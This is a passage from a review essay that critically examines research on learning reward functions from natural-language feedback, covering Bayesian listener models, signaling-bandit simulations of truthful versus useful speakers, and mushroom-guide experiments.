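where w is the list of weights it is trying to find and the noise has a variance of 1/2. Before the first message, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. Bayesian regression then updates the weights after every message.

One of the teachers' messages was "The light-blue squares are high valued", with a sentiment of +13. It names a single feature, so f is 1 for light-blue squares and 0 for everything else. The new estimate is an average of the old mean and the sentiment, each weighted by one over its variance:

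(0 × 1/25 + 13 × 2) / (1/25 + 2) = 12.7

After one sentence, the standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.7. The program now assigns nearly all its probability to light-blue squares being worth between 11 and 14 points, although nothing in the game is worth more than 10. The regression treats sentiment as points, but the 13 only reflects how positive the wording is.

Praise is harder to use because it covers everything the learner picked up. Suppose the learner took three pink squares and a yellow circle, and the teacher wrote "Keep it up excellent", which has a sentiment of +17. If each combination of colour and shape counts as one feature, f is 3/4 for pink squares and 1/4 for yellow circles, and the estimates become 19.8 and 6.6. If taking the yellow circle was a mistake, its positive estimate is wrong. If the teacher later says that yellow circles are bad, with a sentiment of −16, the estimate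 for yellow circles drops to −15.5 and the one for pink squares rises to 26.9, because the regression now attributes all of the earlier praise to pink squares. The best argument for using regression here is that it can reinterpret a vague message in light of a clear one.

### Three learners

The program described so far is the "literal" learner. The "pragmatic" learner adds two biases based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. If a message mentions something without expressing sentiment, as in "pink circles", it assigns a sentiment of +15. After each update, it makes a second update with a sentiment of −30 to all the features the message left out, on the assumption that people mention what matters.

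Despite its name, this program has no speaker model to invert, so it isn't a pragmatic listener in the RSA sense. The researchers chose the size of the penalty instead of deriving it from what else the teacher could have said. The penalty is also odd because a feature that doesn't matter should have a weight of 0, and repeated pushes towards −30 take the weight well below 0. When Sumers and colleagues added a speaker model in their 2022 mushroom study, inferences about unmentioned features followed from the model.

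The third learner is a small neural network with no hand-written rules about language. It takes the words of the message and a count of what the learner collected, and outputs nine numbers, one for each combination of colour and shape. Successful rounds far outnumbered unsuccessful ones in the recorded games, so Sumers and colleagues dropped many of them to keep the network from becoming biased toward positive predictions. That left only 388 rounds for training and testing. To enlarge the dataset, they rewrote each round for all 36 reward functions, swapping colours and shapes in both the message and the objects. They always tested the network on teachers and reward functions that were not in its training data.

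### Replayed and live teaching

The researchers tested the programs in two ways. In the replayed test, each program received the recorded messages from one human game and a record of what the human learner had collected in each round. In the live test, 148 new participants from Prolific, another recruitment site, each taught one of the programs. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten levels.

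| Learner | Replayed | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| "Pragmatic" | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

All three programs did better with live teachers than with recorded messages, which may be because the recorded messages were written in response to someone else's mistakes. If a program keeps collecting yellow circles and the human learner never touched one, no recorded message will correct it, whereas a live teacher can see the problem and mention it. The statistical analysis found no overall difference between live and replayed games, but the advantage of live teaching grew over the rounds (p = 0.02), which fits this explanation reasonably well. The live teachers also came from a different site, which could have affected the scores, though a difference between the two groups of teachers would more likely show up from the first round.

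Replaying also changed the ranking. The literal learner beat the network by 5 points on recorded messages but tied with it live. In any study that tests listener models on a fixed set of recorded conversations, such as the flight-booking corpus that Lin and colleagues collected, the model that does best on the recordings may therefore not be the best in live conversation.

Across live and replayed games combined, the "pragmatic" learner beat the literal one by 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) and the network by 11.5 (3.7 to 19.4). The literal learner beat the network by 3.8 points (−4.3 to 11.8), so there may well be no real difference between them. According to the paper's abstract, both hand-built learners improved significantly on the network, but the analysis shows this only for the two taken together.

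In a further test, the programs learned from a random mix of messages from all the teachers and were scored on 100 new levels. The "pragmatic" learner scored 58.2 with only descriptive messages, 50.4 with only evaluative ones and 31.7 with only imperative ones. The literal learner scored 40.6 on the descriptive messages, so the two biases helped most there. The network scored 53.2 on them, and it also beat the literal learner when given all the messages. It seems to have had trouble with the habits of individual teachers, which average out when the messages come from many people. It also misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

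### What a good score leaves open

Sumers and colleagues conclude that their programs can recover a person's reward function. Their evidence is the score, which doesn't show how close the estimated weights are to the true ones, even on the 100 new levels. In the example above, the estimate for pink squares reached 26.9 when the true value can't exceed 10, but the program would still collect pink squares and avoid yellow circles.

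*Show or Tell?*, an earlier paper (2020) by members of the same team, used nearly the same game and estimated each human learner's weights from the objects they chose in the last three rounds. When teachers could see the colours and shapes, learners who watched demonstrations scored about the same as learners who read chat messages. But judging by their weights, the demonstration group had mainly learned that circles were good, and only the chat group had learned how much better pink circles were than the rest.

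The comparison with human learners, 42.8 against 44.3, is also loose. Human learners, unlike the programs, saw their running score. This probably helped them, because in the 2020 game people with no teacher, who had only their score to learn from, averaged 59 points, compared with 100 for people whose teachers chatted to them. But human learners also had to steer a robot against the clock, while the programs only had to pick one of the 124 sets of objects within reach. The first difference favors the people and the second favors the programs. Nobody knows which is larger, so the similar scores don't show that the program understood the messages about as well as people did.

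The "pragmatic" learner's success is weaker evidence for pragmatic theory than its name suggests. The researchers set the sentiment scale, the noise and the −30 penalty by grid search, trying many values and keeping the ones that worked best. If they searched on the recorded games, the replayed scores are somewhat inflated. The live scores are more convincing because they come from new teachers, but they show only that two rules of thumb help in this game.

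The researchers didn't test a speaker model either. They found that people shifted from description to praise as they taught, but they had no formula that predicted this in advance. A speaker who cares about the listener's future choices might well describe the objects while there is a lot to learn and say "good job" once there isn't, but someone who is getting tired of typing might make the same shift.

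### The learners dated, the design didn't

The technology behind the three learners is obsolete. Language models can now read a correction and act on it, so there is no longer a reason to build a listener from a sentiment tool and a list of synonyms for "pink". *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which such models use verbal feedback, either immediately or as training data.

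The experimental design has lasted better. A teacher knows something that the learner doesn't and is free to choose the words, and the experimenter knows the correct answer. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses the same design, with a language model as the student and a teacher that can see information such as the correct solution. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) had 120 people play simple video games, some of them with written advice from an earlier player, and gave the same advice to a computational model. Their model also includes a speaker model for free text, which the 2020 study lacked. It uses a language model to estimate how likely a person with certain beliefs about a game would be to write a particular piece of advice.

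Later papers also use the three forms of feedback. The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) uses them to summarise how people teach through language. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists descriptive feedback as one of six types that a reward model can learn from, and defines it as a qualitative judgement about features.

### When words teach more than showing

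Researchers can also use the teaching game to find out when language is worth the effort. A 2023 journal article, again called *Show or Tell?*, compared chat messages with demonstrations, in which the teacher replayed the level while the learner watched. Its first experiment had 416 participants in 208 pairs. Objects were now worth either +1 or −1 and varied in colour (blue or pink), shape (square or triangle) and fill (solid or hollow), giving eight kinds. At the end, learners stated the value of each kind, so the researchers could measure learning without relying on the score.

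The rules came in three levels of complexity. The simplest depended on a single feature, such as all blue objects being good. A more complex rule was that solid pink and hollow blue shapes were good and the rest were bad. People learned more from language than from demonstration overall, and the difference grew as the rules became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045).

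A teacher who collects a solid pink square and a hollow blue square has shown the learner two good objects, but the learner may conclude that squares are good. The teacher can prevent this with one sentence saying that solid pink and hollow blue shapes are good.

The second experiment, with 568 participants, tested whether language did better because teachers could name the features. The researchers hid the colours, shapes and fills from some teachers, who saw only where the good and bad objects were. Those who wrote messages had to resort to remarks such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which were little use in the next round, when the objects changed. Their learners learned much less, and even with the simplest rule they earned less than learners who watched demonstrations. In the 2020 game, learners in this position had scored no better than people with no teacher.

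Demonstrations hardly suffered when the teacher couldn't see the features. Three-quarters of them achieved the highest possible score for the level, which a teacher can do without knowing what the objects look like to the learner. The learner then has to guess the reason for each choice. With the harder of the two rules, teachers who demonstrated rated the game as easy, while their learners rated it as hard. In the chat groups, both teachers and learners found the game easy when the teacher could see the features and hard when the teacher couldn't.

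## Truthful or useful: what speakers aim at (2021–2024)

Someone who describes their tastes may want the listener to know the truth or to choose well for them. Usually one sentence does both. But suppose the woman ordering lunch likes spicy food only a little, and her assistant picks almost at random unless it has a strong reason not to. Saying "I love spicy food" would be an exaggeration, but it would get her better lunches than the truth would. A listener model that assumes she is being truthful will give spice a larger weight than one that assumes she is just trying to get a good lunch.

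### Beliefs or actions

The dispute goes back to two of Grice's maxims of conversation. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. The maxim of relation is only "Be relevant." Theorists have long argued about which should give way when the two conflict.

The best argument for putting truth first is that speakers seldom know what a hearer will do with their words. An accurate belief about the woman's tastes helps with every menu, while a convenient falsehood may help only with today's. The standard RSA speaker is built on this idea and never says anything false. Linglib's *The Identity Decision Problem* gives a theoretical result that also supports putting truth first. Having accurate beliefs is a special case of choosing well, in which the hearer guesses the state of the world and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On this theory,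 a speaker who tried to be useful for every decision a hearer could face would end up telling the truth.

Hearers also seem to care about accuracy for its own sake. In two online experiments with 801 people, Altay and Mercier (2020) found that relevance is socially rewarded, but not when it sacrifices accuracy (*Relevance Is Socially Rewarded, But Not at the Price of Accuracy*). Senders tell the truth more often than standard theory predicts even when they could gain by misleading their audience, as in the economic experiment *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (2016), though they also deceive.

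Those who put usefulness first reply that beliefs have no consequences until somebody acts on them. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. It might be equally informative to mention a passing cloud or an oncoming car, but only the car is worth mentioning. Grice himself thought that informativeness should extend to influencing what others do. People also bend the truth to be helpful. According to *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), people often round the time to a multiple of five minutes, but give it exactly to someone who is setting a watch. If truth always came first, it would be hard to explain why how precise people are depends on what the hearer is about to do.

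Many linguists take a middle position and define relevance by a question under discussion, such as whether the road is clear. Linglib includes a proof that any such question can be restated as a decision, but that some decisions can't be reduced to a question. A question only sorts the possible states of the world into answers, while a decision also has stakes. For example, ordering a dish that is slightly too hot is a smaller mistake than ordering one that is inedible.

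### A game with better and worse choices

Reference games can't settle the dispute. In the version that Franke and Degen describe, the listener acts by picking one of the possible meanings, and both players get 1 if the pick is right and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is then the probability that the listener picks the target. A speaker who wants the listener to believe the right thing will therefore prefer the same words as one who wants the listener to do the right thing.

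Sumers and colleagues designed a game called signaling bandits to separate truthfulness from usefulness. It is a contextual bandit with a speaker added. The 2021 simulations used coloured shapes, and the later experiments used mushrooms with the same values. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2. Spots add 1, a solid pattern adds 0 and stripes subtract 1, so a green spotted mushroom is worth 3 and a blue striped one −3.

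The listener sees three mushrooms and has to pick one without knowing any of these values. The speaker knows them all and can send one message, which gives a value for a single feature, such as "spotted is +1". With six features and five possible values there are 30 messages, and only six of them are true.

The literal listener believes the message and treats every other feature as worth 0 on average. It then chooses by softmax:

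π(a | u, s) ∝ exp(β_L · expected reward of a after hearing u)

Here s is the set of mushrooms on offer, and β_L sets how reliably the listener takes the one that looks best. The simulations compared three speakers, which differ only in how they score an utterance:

Belief speaker: U(u) = ln L₀(w | u)

Action speaker: U(u) = ln π(a* | u, s)

Combined speaker: U(u) = Σₐ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w)

The belief speaker chooses utterances that lead the listener to give the true weights a high probability. The action speaker first identifies the best option, a*, then chooses utterances that lead the listener to take it. The combined speaker chooses utterances that maximize the listener's earnings, whichever option the listener takes. The action speaker would tell the friend at the kerb something like "Cross after that car passes!", while the combined speaker would say something like "Look both ways!"

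As a check, Sumers and colleagues first built a reference game within signaling bandits, with one object worth 200 points and two worth nothing. All three speakers chose at random between the same two true messages, and the listener found the target half the time. The researchers then gave the speakers all 84 possible sets of three objects, using the values above. They measured the average reward each message earned in the set the speaker had seen and across all 84 sets.

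| Speaker | True messages | Listener picks the best option | Reward in the set seen | Reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 50% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.522 |

The belief speaker picks a true message at random, because all true messages are equally informative about the weights. A third of the time it sends "red is 0" or "solid is 0", which gives the listener no basis for choosing. The action speaker gets the listener to choose the best option most often but earns less than the combined speaker, because it ignores which option the listener takes otherwise.

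Some of the false messages in the table come from noise in how the speakers choose. They choose by softmax, so they often send messages that aren't their best, and a speaker choosing among the 30 messages completely at random would be truthful 20% of the time. But when Sumers and colleagues removed the noise, the action speaker was still truthful only 46% of the time and the combined speaker 49%.

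The last column suggests only a small penalty for lying. Across all sets, the combined speaker's messages score 0.522, compared with 0.539 for the belief speaker's. Without noise, the combined speaker's messages score 0.710. The belief speaker is a low standard because it chooses true messages without regard to the decision, and such messages are often useless.

### Why a useful speaker exaggerates

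Suppose the patch holds a red spotted mushroom (worth 1), a red solid one (0) and a blue striped one (−3). With β_L = 3, as in the simulations, the true message "spotted is +1" makes the listener choose the spotted mushroom 91% of the time. Half of its mistakes are choosing the mushroom worth −3, so the average reward is 0.77. With the false message "spotted is +2", the listener chooses the spotted mushroom 99.5% of the time and the average reward rises to 0.99. The listener makes fewer mistakes when it believes the difference in value is bigger, so overstating the value of spots compensates for its unreliability.

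A speaker may have reason to say something false even to a perfectly reliable listener, because one message may not be enough to convey the relevant truths. Suppose a patch has a red solid mushroom (worth 0), a red striped one (−1) and a blue spotted one (−1). No true message singles out the solid one, which is the best. "Blue is −2" leaves both red mushrooms as options, "striped is −1" leaves the solid and the spotted, and "spotted is +1" points to the wrong mushroom. "Solid is +1" is false, but it leads the listener to the solid mushroom. If the listener still believes it at a later patch with a blue solid mushroom (−2) and a red spotted one (1), it could lead them to choose the worse one.

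In a third simulation, the speakers chose what to say based on all nine objects at once, as a person might if they expected the listener to face many different choices. Both useful speakers became more truthful, with the action speaker telling the truth 44% of the time and the combined speaker 53%. The combined speaker's reward across all sets rose from 0.522 to 0.949. Without noise, the combined speaker always said "green is +2", which is true and earns 1.28. The action speaker's choice depended only on the single best object, the equivalent of a green spotted mushroom, so it was equally likely to say that spots were worth 2, and it earned 0.958.

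Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that speakers who consider more of the listener's choices have a reason to be truthful. Their formulas support a weaker conclusion. Averaged over all 84 sets, "spotted is +1" scores 0.56 and the false "spotted is +2" scores 0.64, so this exaggeration is more useful in the long run too. The combined speaker's perfect honesty about green also depends on the scale stopping at 2, because "green is +3" would score higher than the truth if it were available. Considering more choices removes the incentive to invent values, such as "solid is +1", which scores zero on average, but it doesn't stop speakers from overstating values that have the right sign.

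Overstatement can backfire only if the listener faces choices that depend on the exact size of a weight, such as choosing between a red spotted mushroom and a guaranteed 1.5 points. The theoretical argument that truth serves all decisions covers such choices, but the mushroom game has few of them.

### What people chose to say

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, tested these ideas on people in two experiments. Participants played a guide who helps tourists pick tasty mushrooms. The researchers modelled them with a speaker that values both truth and usefulness:

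U(u) = λ · usefulness + (1 − λ) · truth

Usefulness is the tourist's expected reward, as it was for the 2021 combined speaker. Truth is +1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. The 2023 paper also calls this model "combined", but the 2021 combined speaker had no term for truth, so "mixed speaker" is a less confusing label. Only truth counts for the mixed speaker at λ = 0, and only usefulness at λ = 1.

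In the first experiment, participants chose freely from the 30 messages. In the second, they saw a patch and a ready-made message, and used a slider to show whether they would say it or stay silent. In each experiment, one group's instructions stressed truth, another's stressed usefulness, and a third's were neutral. (When Liu and colleagues later ran the game on language models, they allowed the guide to lie in the usefulness instruction, and said in the truth instruction that it didn't matter which mushrooms the tourists picked.) Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, which the co-author Robert Hawkins hosts, lists the values of λ that best fit each group.

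| Instructions | λ when choosing a message | λ when deciding whether to say one |
|---|---|---|
| Truth stressed | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness stressed | 0.85 | 0.90 |

No group was at 0 or 1. People told to stick to the truth still favoured true statements that helped the tourist, and people told to be useful still gave truth some weight. In the first experiment, Sumers and colleagues found that participants pursued both goals together and that neither goal alone explained their choices.

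Under the formula, replacing a true message with a false one lowers the speaker's utility by 2(1 − λ), so it is worthwhile only if the false message earns the tourist more than 2(1 − λ)/λ extra points. For the neutral group in the first experiment, that threshold is 1.6 points, but the best false message in this game never beats the best true one by more than about half a point. Apart from noise, a speaker with the neutral group's λ would therefore always tell the truth, and its concern for the tourist would affect only which true message it chose. With the usefulness group's λ of 0.85, the threshold falls to 0.35 points, which is low enough to make "solid is +1" worth saying at the patch where no true message would help the tourist.

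Speakers who can choose any message therefore rarely have to decide between truth and usefulness, but the second experiment forced them to. At the patch with the red spotted, red solid and blue striped mushrooms, a tourist who is told nothing picks at random and averages −0.67. The false message "red is +1" steers the tourist away from the blue mushroom and raises the average to 0.42. A true message can also do harm. If the only spotted mushroom is a blue one, worth −1, then "spotted is +1" will send the tourist to it.

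Liu and colleagues' plot of the human data shows that participants with neutral instructions became more willing to say something false the more it would help. GPT-4 Turbo with a neutral prompt refused false messages however helpful they were. The participants' graded trade-off is hard to reconcile with any theory in which one maxim overrules the other. According to Linglib, the data even falsify Relevance Theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's view that relevance is what matters in communication, because that theory predicts λ = 1. This conclusion depends on equating relevance with the points a tourist earns, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have interpreted relevance in several ways.

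The neutral groups differed considerably, with a λ of 0.55 in one task and 0.75 in the other. If silence counts as 0 for truth, a λ of 0.75 means that people would tell a lie to gain the tourist a third of a point. Perhaps agreeing to a sentence that someone else has written feels less like lying than picking it from a list. λ seems to depend on the task, and it also changed a lot with the instructions, so a designer can't measure it once and use that value in every listener model.

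A single λ for a whole group also can't show whether everyone compromises or some people care about truth and others about usefulness. Similarly, in the reference games, an average score close to guessing concealed the fact that people reasoned in quite different ways.

The truth term is also crude. It penalizes a speaker equally for saying that spots are worth 2 or −2 when they are worth 1, although most people would call the first an exaggeration and the second a plain lie. The model also did not capture a preference for positive messages. Linglib adds a penalty for negative messages to account for what the first experiment's fit left unexplained. If people avoid saying what they dislike, a listener that doesn't account for this will interpret their silence too favorably.

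Later research has found support for both sides. *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* (2025) studies a helper who can see where the monsters are in a grid and must decide what, if anything, to tell the player. It measures relevance by how much better the player's actions turn out. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* finds that how much an answer changes someone's beliefs predicts how relevant people judge it to be. The two results are compatible because the second paper treats practical relevance as a separate notion, and judging a remark is a different task from deciding whether to make it.

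### What a listener loses by assuming the wrong goal

The 2023 experiments were about speakers, but we can use the mixed speaker to work out what a mistaken listener would lose. Suppose a pragmatic listener knows that spots are worth either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and that the speaker was looking at the patch with the red spotted, red solid and blue striped mushrooms. The speaker chooses between "spotted is +1" and "spotted is +2", and says "spotted is +2". With the speaker's β set at 2, the listener's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions about the speaker.

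| Assumed speaker | Probability that spots are worth 2 |
|---|---|
| Belief speaker, never says anything false | 100% |
| Mixed speaker, λ = 0.55 | 84% |
| Useful speaker, λ = 1 | 52% |

If people speak like the neutral group in the first experiment, 84% is the right answer. Assuming a belief speaker makes the listener overconfident. When it is wrong, it can't recover, because it has given the true value a probability of zero, which no later message can raise. Assuming pure usefulness makes the listener underconfident, so it learns almost nothing from a message that was probably true.

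The wrong assumption also affects what a listener infers from the speaker's choice of topic. A belief speaker chooses which truth to tell without looking at the options, so its choice of topic gives no information about them. Real guides tended to talk about what mattered at the patch in front of them. Similarly, a woman who tells her assistant "no onions, please" may have seen onions on today's menu, and a listener that ignores that possibility could conclude that she dislikes onions more than all the foods she didn't mention.

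The mushroom guide knows facts about mushrooms and the tourist eats the result, whereas the woman is stating her own preferences and will eat the lunch herself. The same formulas apply to both cases, on the assumption that the speaker wants the listener's reward to be high. But someone who has to live with the listener's choices has more reason to exaggerate, so the woman's λ could well be higher than that of a guide advising a fictional tourist.

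## The mushroom-guide experiment: what speakers chose to say (2022)

In a workshop paper in April 2022, Sumers and colleagues introduced their horizon speaker, a model of when a helpful person should name an action and when they should explain what is good. They had no evidence that people talk this way, and wrote that future work should validate the model with behavioural data. They ran the experiment later that year and concluded in *How to talk so AI will learn* that their speaker model "predicts human behavior".

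### A speaker who looks ahead

The model extends the useful speaker of the 2021 simulations, which scored a message by what the listener would earn from the options in view. The new speaker also counts what the listener will earn later, at patches that neither of them has seen yet:

present(u) = Σₐ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w)

future(u) = the average of present(u) over all 84 possible patches

U(u) = (1/H) · present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · future(u)

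H is the horizon, the number of patches the tourist will visit. If the tourist will visit only the visible patch, H is 1 and future patches don't affect the score. With H = 4, the visible patch counts for a quarter of the score and the unknown ones for three quarters. The speaker then chooses what to say by softmax, as before.

The speaker can now also give instructions, so these need a literal meaning too. A literal listener who hears "take the spotted red one" takes that mushroom wherever it grows and otherwise picks one at random. Descriptions work as they did in 2021, with β_L again set to 3.

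Take a patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). "Take the spotted red one" earns 1.00 here. But only a third of all patches contain that mushroom, and at the others the tourist picks at random among mushrooms that average −1/8, so its future reward is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1/8) = 0.25

The same calculation gives any other instruction a future reward of a quarter of the named mushroom's value. Even "take the spotted green one", which names the best mushroom in the game, has a future reward of only 0.75.

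"Blue is −2" is almost as useful as the instruction at this patch because it tells the tourist to avoid both blue mushrooms, and it also helps at any other patch with a blue mushroom. "Green is +2" is useless here because no mushroom is green, but it is the most useful fact for a tourist to know at other patches.

| | Present | Future | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
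| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | **0.97** | **0.97** | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | −1.33 | −0.03 | 0.62 | **1.02** |

Of the three, the instruction is best at H = 1, the remark about blue from H = 2 to H = 8, and the remark about green from H = 9. The speaker starts talking about absent mushrooms at a lower H when the choice within the patch matters less. For example, in a patch with a solid red (0), a striped red (−1) and a spotted blue mushroom (−1), the best choice earns only two thirds of a point more than a random one, and "green is +2" is already the best remark at H = 2.

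The workshop paper omitted the division by H, using present + (H − 1) · future. This makes no difference for a speaker who always picks the top-scoring utterance, but it makes a noisy speaker more decisive as the horizon grows, because the gaps between the utterances' scores grow too.

*How to talk so your robot will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft of the same paper, states as a theorem that a longer horizon can't lower the future reward of what the speaker says. This is true of the undivided formula, and of a speaker who makes no mistakes, but not always of the divided formula with β = 3. For example, at a patch with a spotted green, a spotted blue and a solid blue mushroom, using the experiment's menu of utterances, the expected future reward is 0.99 at H = 1 and drops to 0.95 as H grows without limit. So much depends on the choice at this patch that a speaker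 with H = 1 rarely says anything unhelpful, and the helpful messages happen to generalise well. The drop is small, and future reward still generally rises with the horizon, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

### Twenty-eight tourists

The researchers recruited 119 people on Prolific and taught them the value of each colour and texture. Anyone who failed a quiz on these values left early with $2 instead of $4. The others each advised 28 tourists, at 28 of the 84 possible patches. For each tourist, they saw one patch in full and zero, one or three further patches with hidden contents, so H was 1, 2 or 4.

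The "Instruct Them" button opened menus for naming one of the nine mushrooms, and the "Teach Them" button opened menus for choosing a feature and a value. The researchers asked for "the most helpful utterance" and never showed participants what the tourists did afterwards, so participants couldn't learn by trial and error which messages worked. They shuffled the values of the colours and textures between participants so that the most eye-catching feature wouldn't always be the most valuable one.

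The simulations had allowed 30 descriptions. Choosing among so many would have been more work than choosing among nine instructions, so the researchers cut them to 16 by dropping red, solid and the value 0. This also removed some tempting lies, such as "solid is +1" in the 2021 simulations. Among the remaining descriptions, a false one could beat the best true one only if it gave the wrong size for a value, as in "spotted is +2".

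Eight more tourists served as attention checks. The researchers fixed the feature for each one, spotted or striped, and participants chose between −1 and +1. Participants had to pick the true value at least seven times to stay in the analysis. Someone inclined to exaggerate would have passed easily, because the checks didn't offer +2 or −2. The honesty in the data therefore can't be the result of excluding exaggerators, though the checks may have suggested to participants that they should tell the truth, since only true answers counted as correct.

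After the quiz and the checks, 99 people remained, and they had produced 2,772 utterances.

### What the guides said

Participants gave 1,203 instructions (43%) and 1,569 descriptions (57%). They favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. According to the appendix, 93 of the 99 participants used both forms, three gave only instructions and three gave only descriptions, although the main text puts the number who used both at 96. People differed widely in how much they favoured each form, but virtually all of them moved towards descriptions as the number of patches to visit grew.

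Sumers and colleagues tested the shift by comparing how often each utterance occurred at different horizons, using a χ² statistic that would average about 26 if the horizon made no difference. The statistic was 336.1 between H = 1 and H = 2 (p < 0.001) and 40.3 between H = 2 and H = 4 (p = 0.04). Dividing it by the number of utterances and taking the square root gives an effect size of 0.43 for the first comparison and 0.15 for the second. Chance alone would produce about 0.12.

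So the first shift is large and beyond doubt, and the second is barely visible. The test also treats all utterances as independent, although each person supplied about nine at every horizon, which is another reason not to lean on a p-value of 0.04. (The reported 26 degrees of freedom don't quite fit a menu of 25 utterances, which should give 24. With 24, p would be about 0.02.)

The model implies roughly this pattern, with a large drop in instructions from H = 1 to H = 2 and a small one from H = 2 to H = 4. At the patch in the table, with β = 3, the model speaker gives an instruction 27% of the time at H = 1, 13% at H = 2 and 12% at H = 4. Adding one unseen patch gives the future half of the weight, and adding two more raises that only to three quarters.

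The instructions people chose also fit the model. When people named a mushroom, it nearly always had a positive value, and 43% of the time it was the spotted green one, which appears in only a third of the patches. Either participants were more likely to give an instruction when this mushroom, the best one, was in view, or they sometimes told tourists to take it if they came across one later. Either would make sense, because this instruction has the highest future reward.

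Contrary to the model's predictions, people almost always stated the true value, with only a handful of falsehoods such as "spotted is −1". A speaker who cares only about the tourist's earnings should often exaggerate to make up for the listener's unreliability. At the patch in the table, the true description "spotted is +1" earns the tourist 0.68, while the exaggeration "spotted is +2" earns 0.98. With β = 3, the model speaker uses the exaggeration 2.5 times as often as the truth at H = 1 and 1.5 times as often at H = 4. Across all 16 descriptions, it tells the truth only about half the time at this patch.

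Sumers and colleagues report this as a notable discrepancy and suggest adding a concern for truth to the speaker's goals, which they did in the 2023 mushroom experiments. The 2022 data alone can't show that people were honest because they valued honesty. The researchers had told participants that tourists "will choose or avoid mushrooms accordingly". Participants who thought this meant tourists follow advice perfectly had nothing to gain by saying +2 when +1 would do. Participants could also open a table of the true values at any time, and copying a number from it takes less effort than working out a better one. Neither explanation requires people to care much about the truth, but each requires some reason to prefer +1, since a speaker who cares only about being useful would be indifferent between +1 and +2 if the listener followed advice perfectly.

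### How far the model predicts what people say

Apart from the shift, the evidence for the speaker model is a comparison of average rewards. At each horizon, the researchers averaged the future reward of the utterances people chose, and did the same for utterances generated by the model with β = 3, a value they had picked because it gave the best results for the listener. They found that the two averages matched closely. Both were low at H = 1 and higher at longer horizons.

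However, guides who say very different things can get nearly the same average reward. At the patch in the table, a guide who always says "blue is −2" scores 0.96 on future reward. A guide who says "take the spotted red one" 30% of the time and "green is +2" the other 70% scores 0.97 without ever mentioning blue. A match in average reward therefore shows that people's messages were about as useful for later patches as the model predicts, but not that the model correctly predicts which messages people choose.

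The model underpredicts how often people give instructions rather than descriptions at H = 1. Applied to all 84 patches with β = 3 and the experiment's menu, the formula predicts that 37% of utterances will be instructions. Choosing at random would give 36%, because nine of the 25 utterances on the menu are instructions. Participants favoured instructions at H = 1, and even across all three horizons they used them 43% of the time. Raising β to 10 makes the modelled speaker less noisy, but only brings the predicted share at H = 1 to about half.

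Descriptions are nearly as good as instructions in this game. At 65 of the 84 patches, some description on the menu singles out the best mushroom, often in an exaggerated version as well as a true one. The model speaker spreads its choices over all of these descriptions, so it chooses the single best instruction less often. When it is limited to the four true descriptions, its share of instructions at H = 1 rises from 37% to 54%, a majority, as in the human data. Some of that rise comes from having fewer descriptions to choose from. Still, it suggests that the model's lack of concern for truth, which explains why it exaggerates more than people do, may also be why it predicts too few instructions.

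A likelihood test would have easily detected all of this, but Sumers and colleagues report no such test and do not compare their speaker with a rival. The experiment counts against the standard belief speaker, which ignores the patch and the itinerary and so predicts no shift. But a guide could also follow a rule of thumb that involves no averaging over future patches. Under this rule, the guide points to the best mushroom if the tourist has one patch to visit, and otherwise mentions the most important true fact about what is in view. The rule predicts a large change between H = 1 and H = 2 and none between H = 2 and H = 4. The second shift was weak, so the reported tests hardly separate the rule from the model. The two make different predictions at patches where the model recommends "green is +2" although nothing green is growing there. The researchers released their data and code, so anyone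 could run the comparison.

In the draft, Sumers and colleagues wrote that the model predicts "spontaneous human behavior". The published version rightly drops "spontaneous", because participants were briefed on the facts from which the model derives the shift from instructions to descriptions. Before the task, a training page headed "Instruct or Teach?" explained that tourists who can't find the named mushroom choose at random, and that teaching gives them general information. The researchers then asked participants to keep the itinerary in mind. Participants understood these facts and acted on them, as the model requires, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have paid attention to the horizon without the briefing.

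The phrase "predicts human behavior" is therefore too strong for what the experiment measured. The experiment shows convincingly that people move from instructions to descriptions when the listener will have to make further choices alone, as the model predicts. The formula's probabilities for individual messages remain largely unchecked. The published results allow a check on exaggeration and on the share of instructions at H = 1, and the probabilities are clearly off in both cases. Sumers later described the experiment more modestly. His doctoral thesis abstract, printed in Princeton University's announcement of his oral examination, *Ted Sumers FPO* (2024), credits the experiments on commands and teaching with showing that a listener can infer the human's reward function. The behavioural support for the speaker model appears in a different part of the thesis, on speakers who care about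 their listener's decisions.

### What the menus left out

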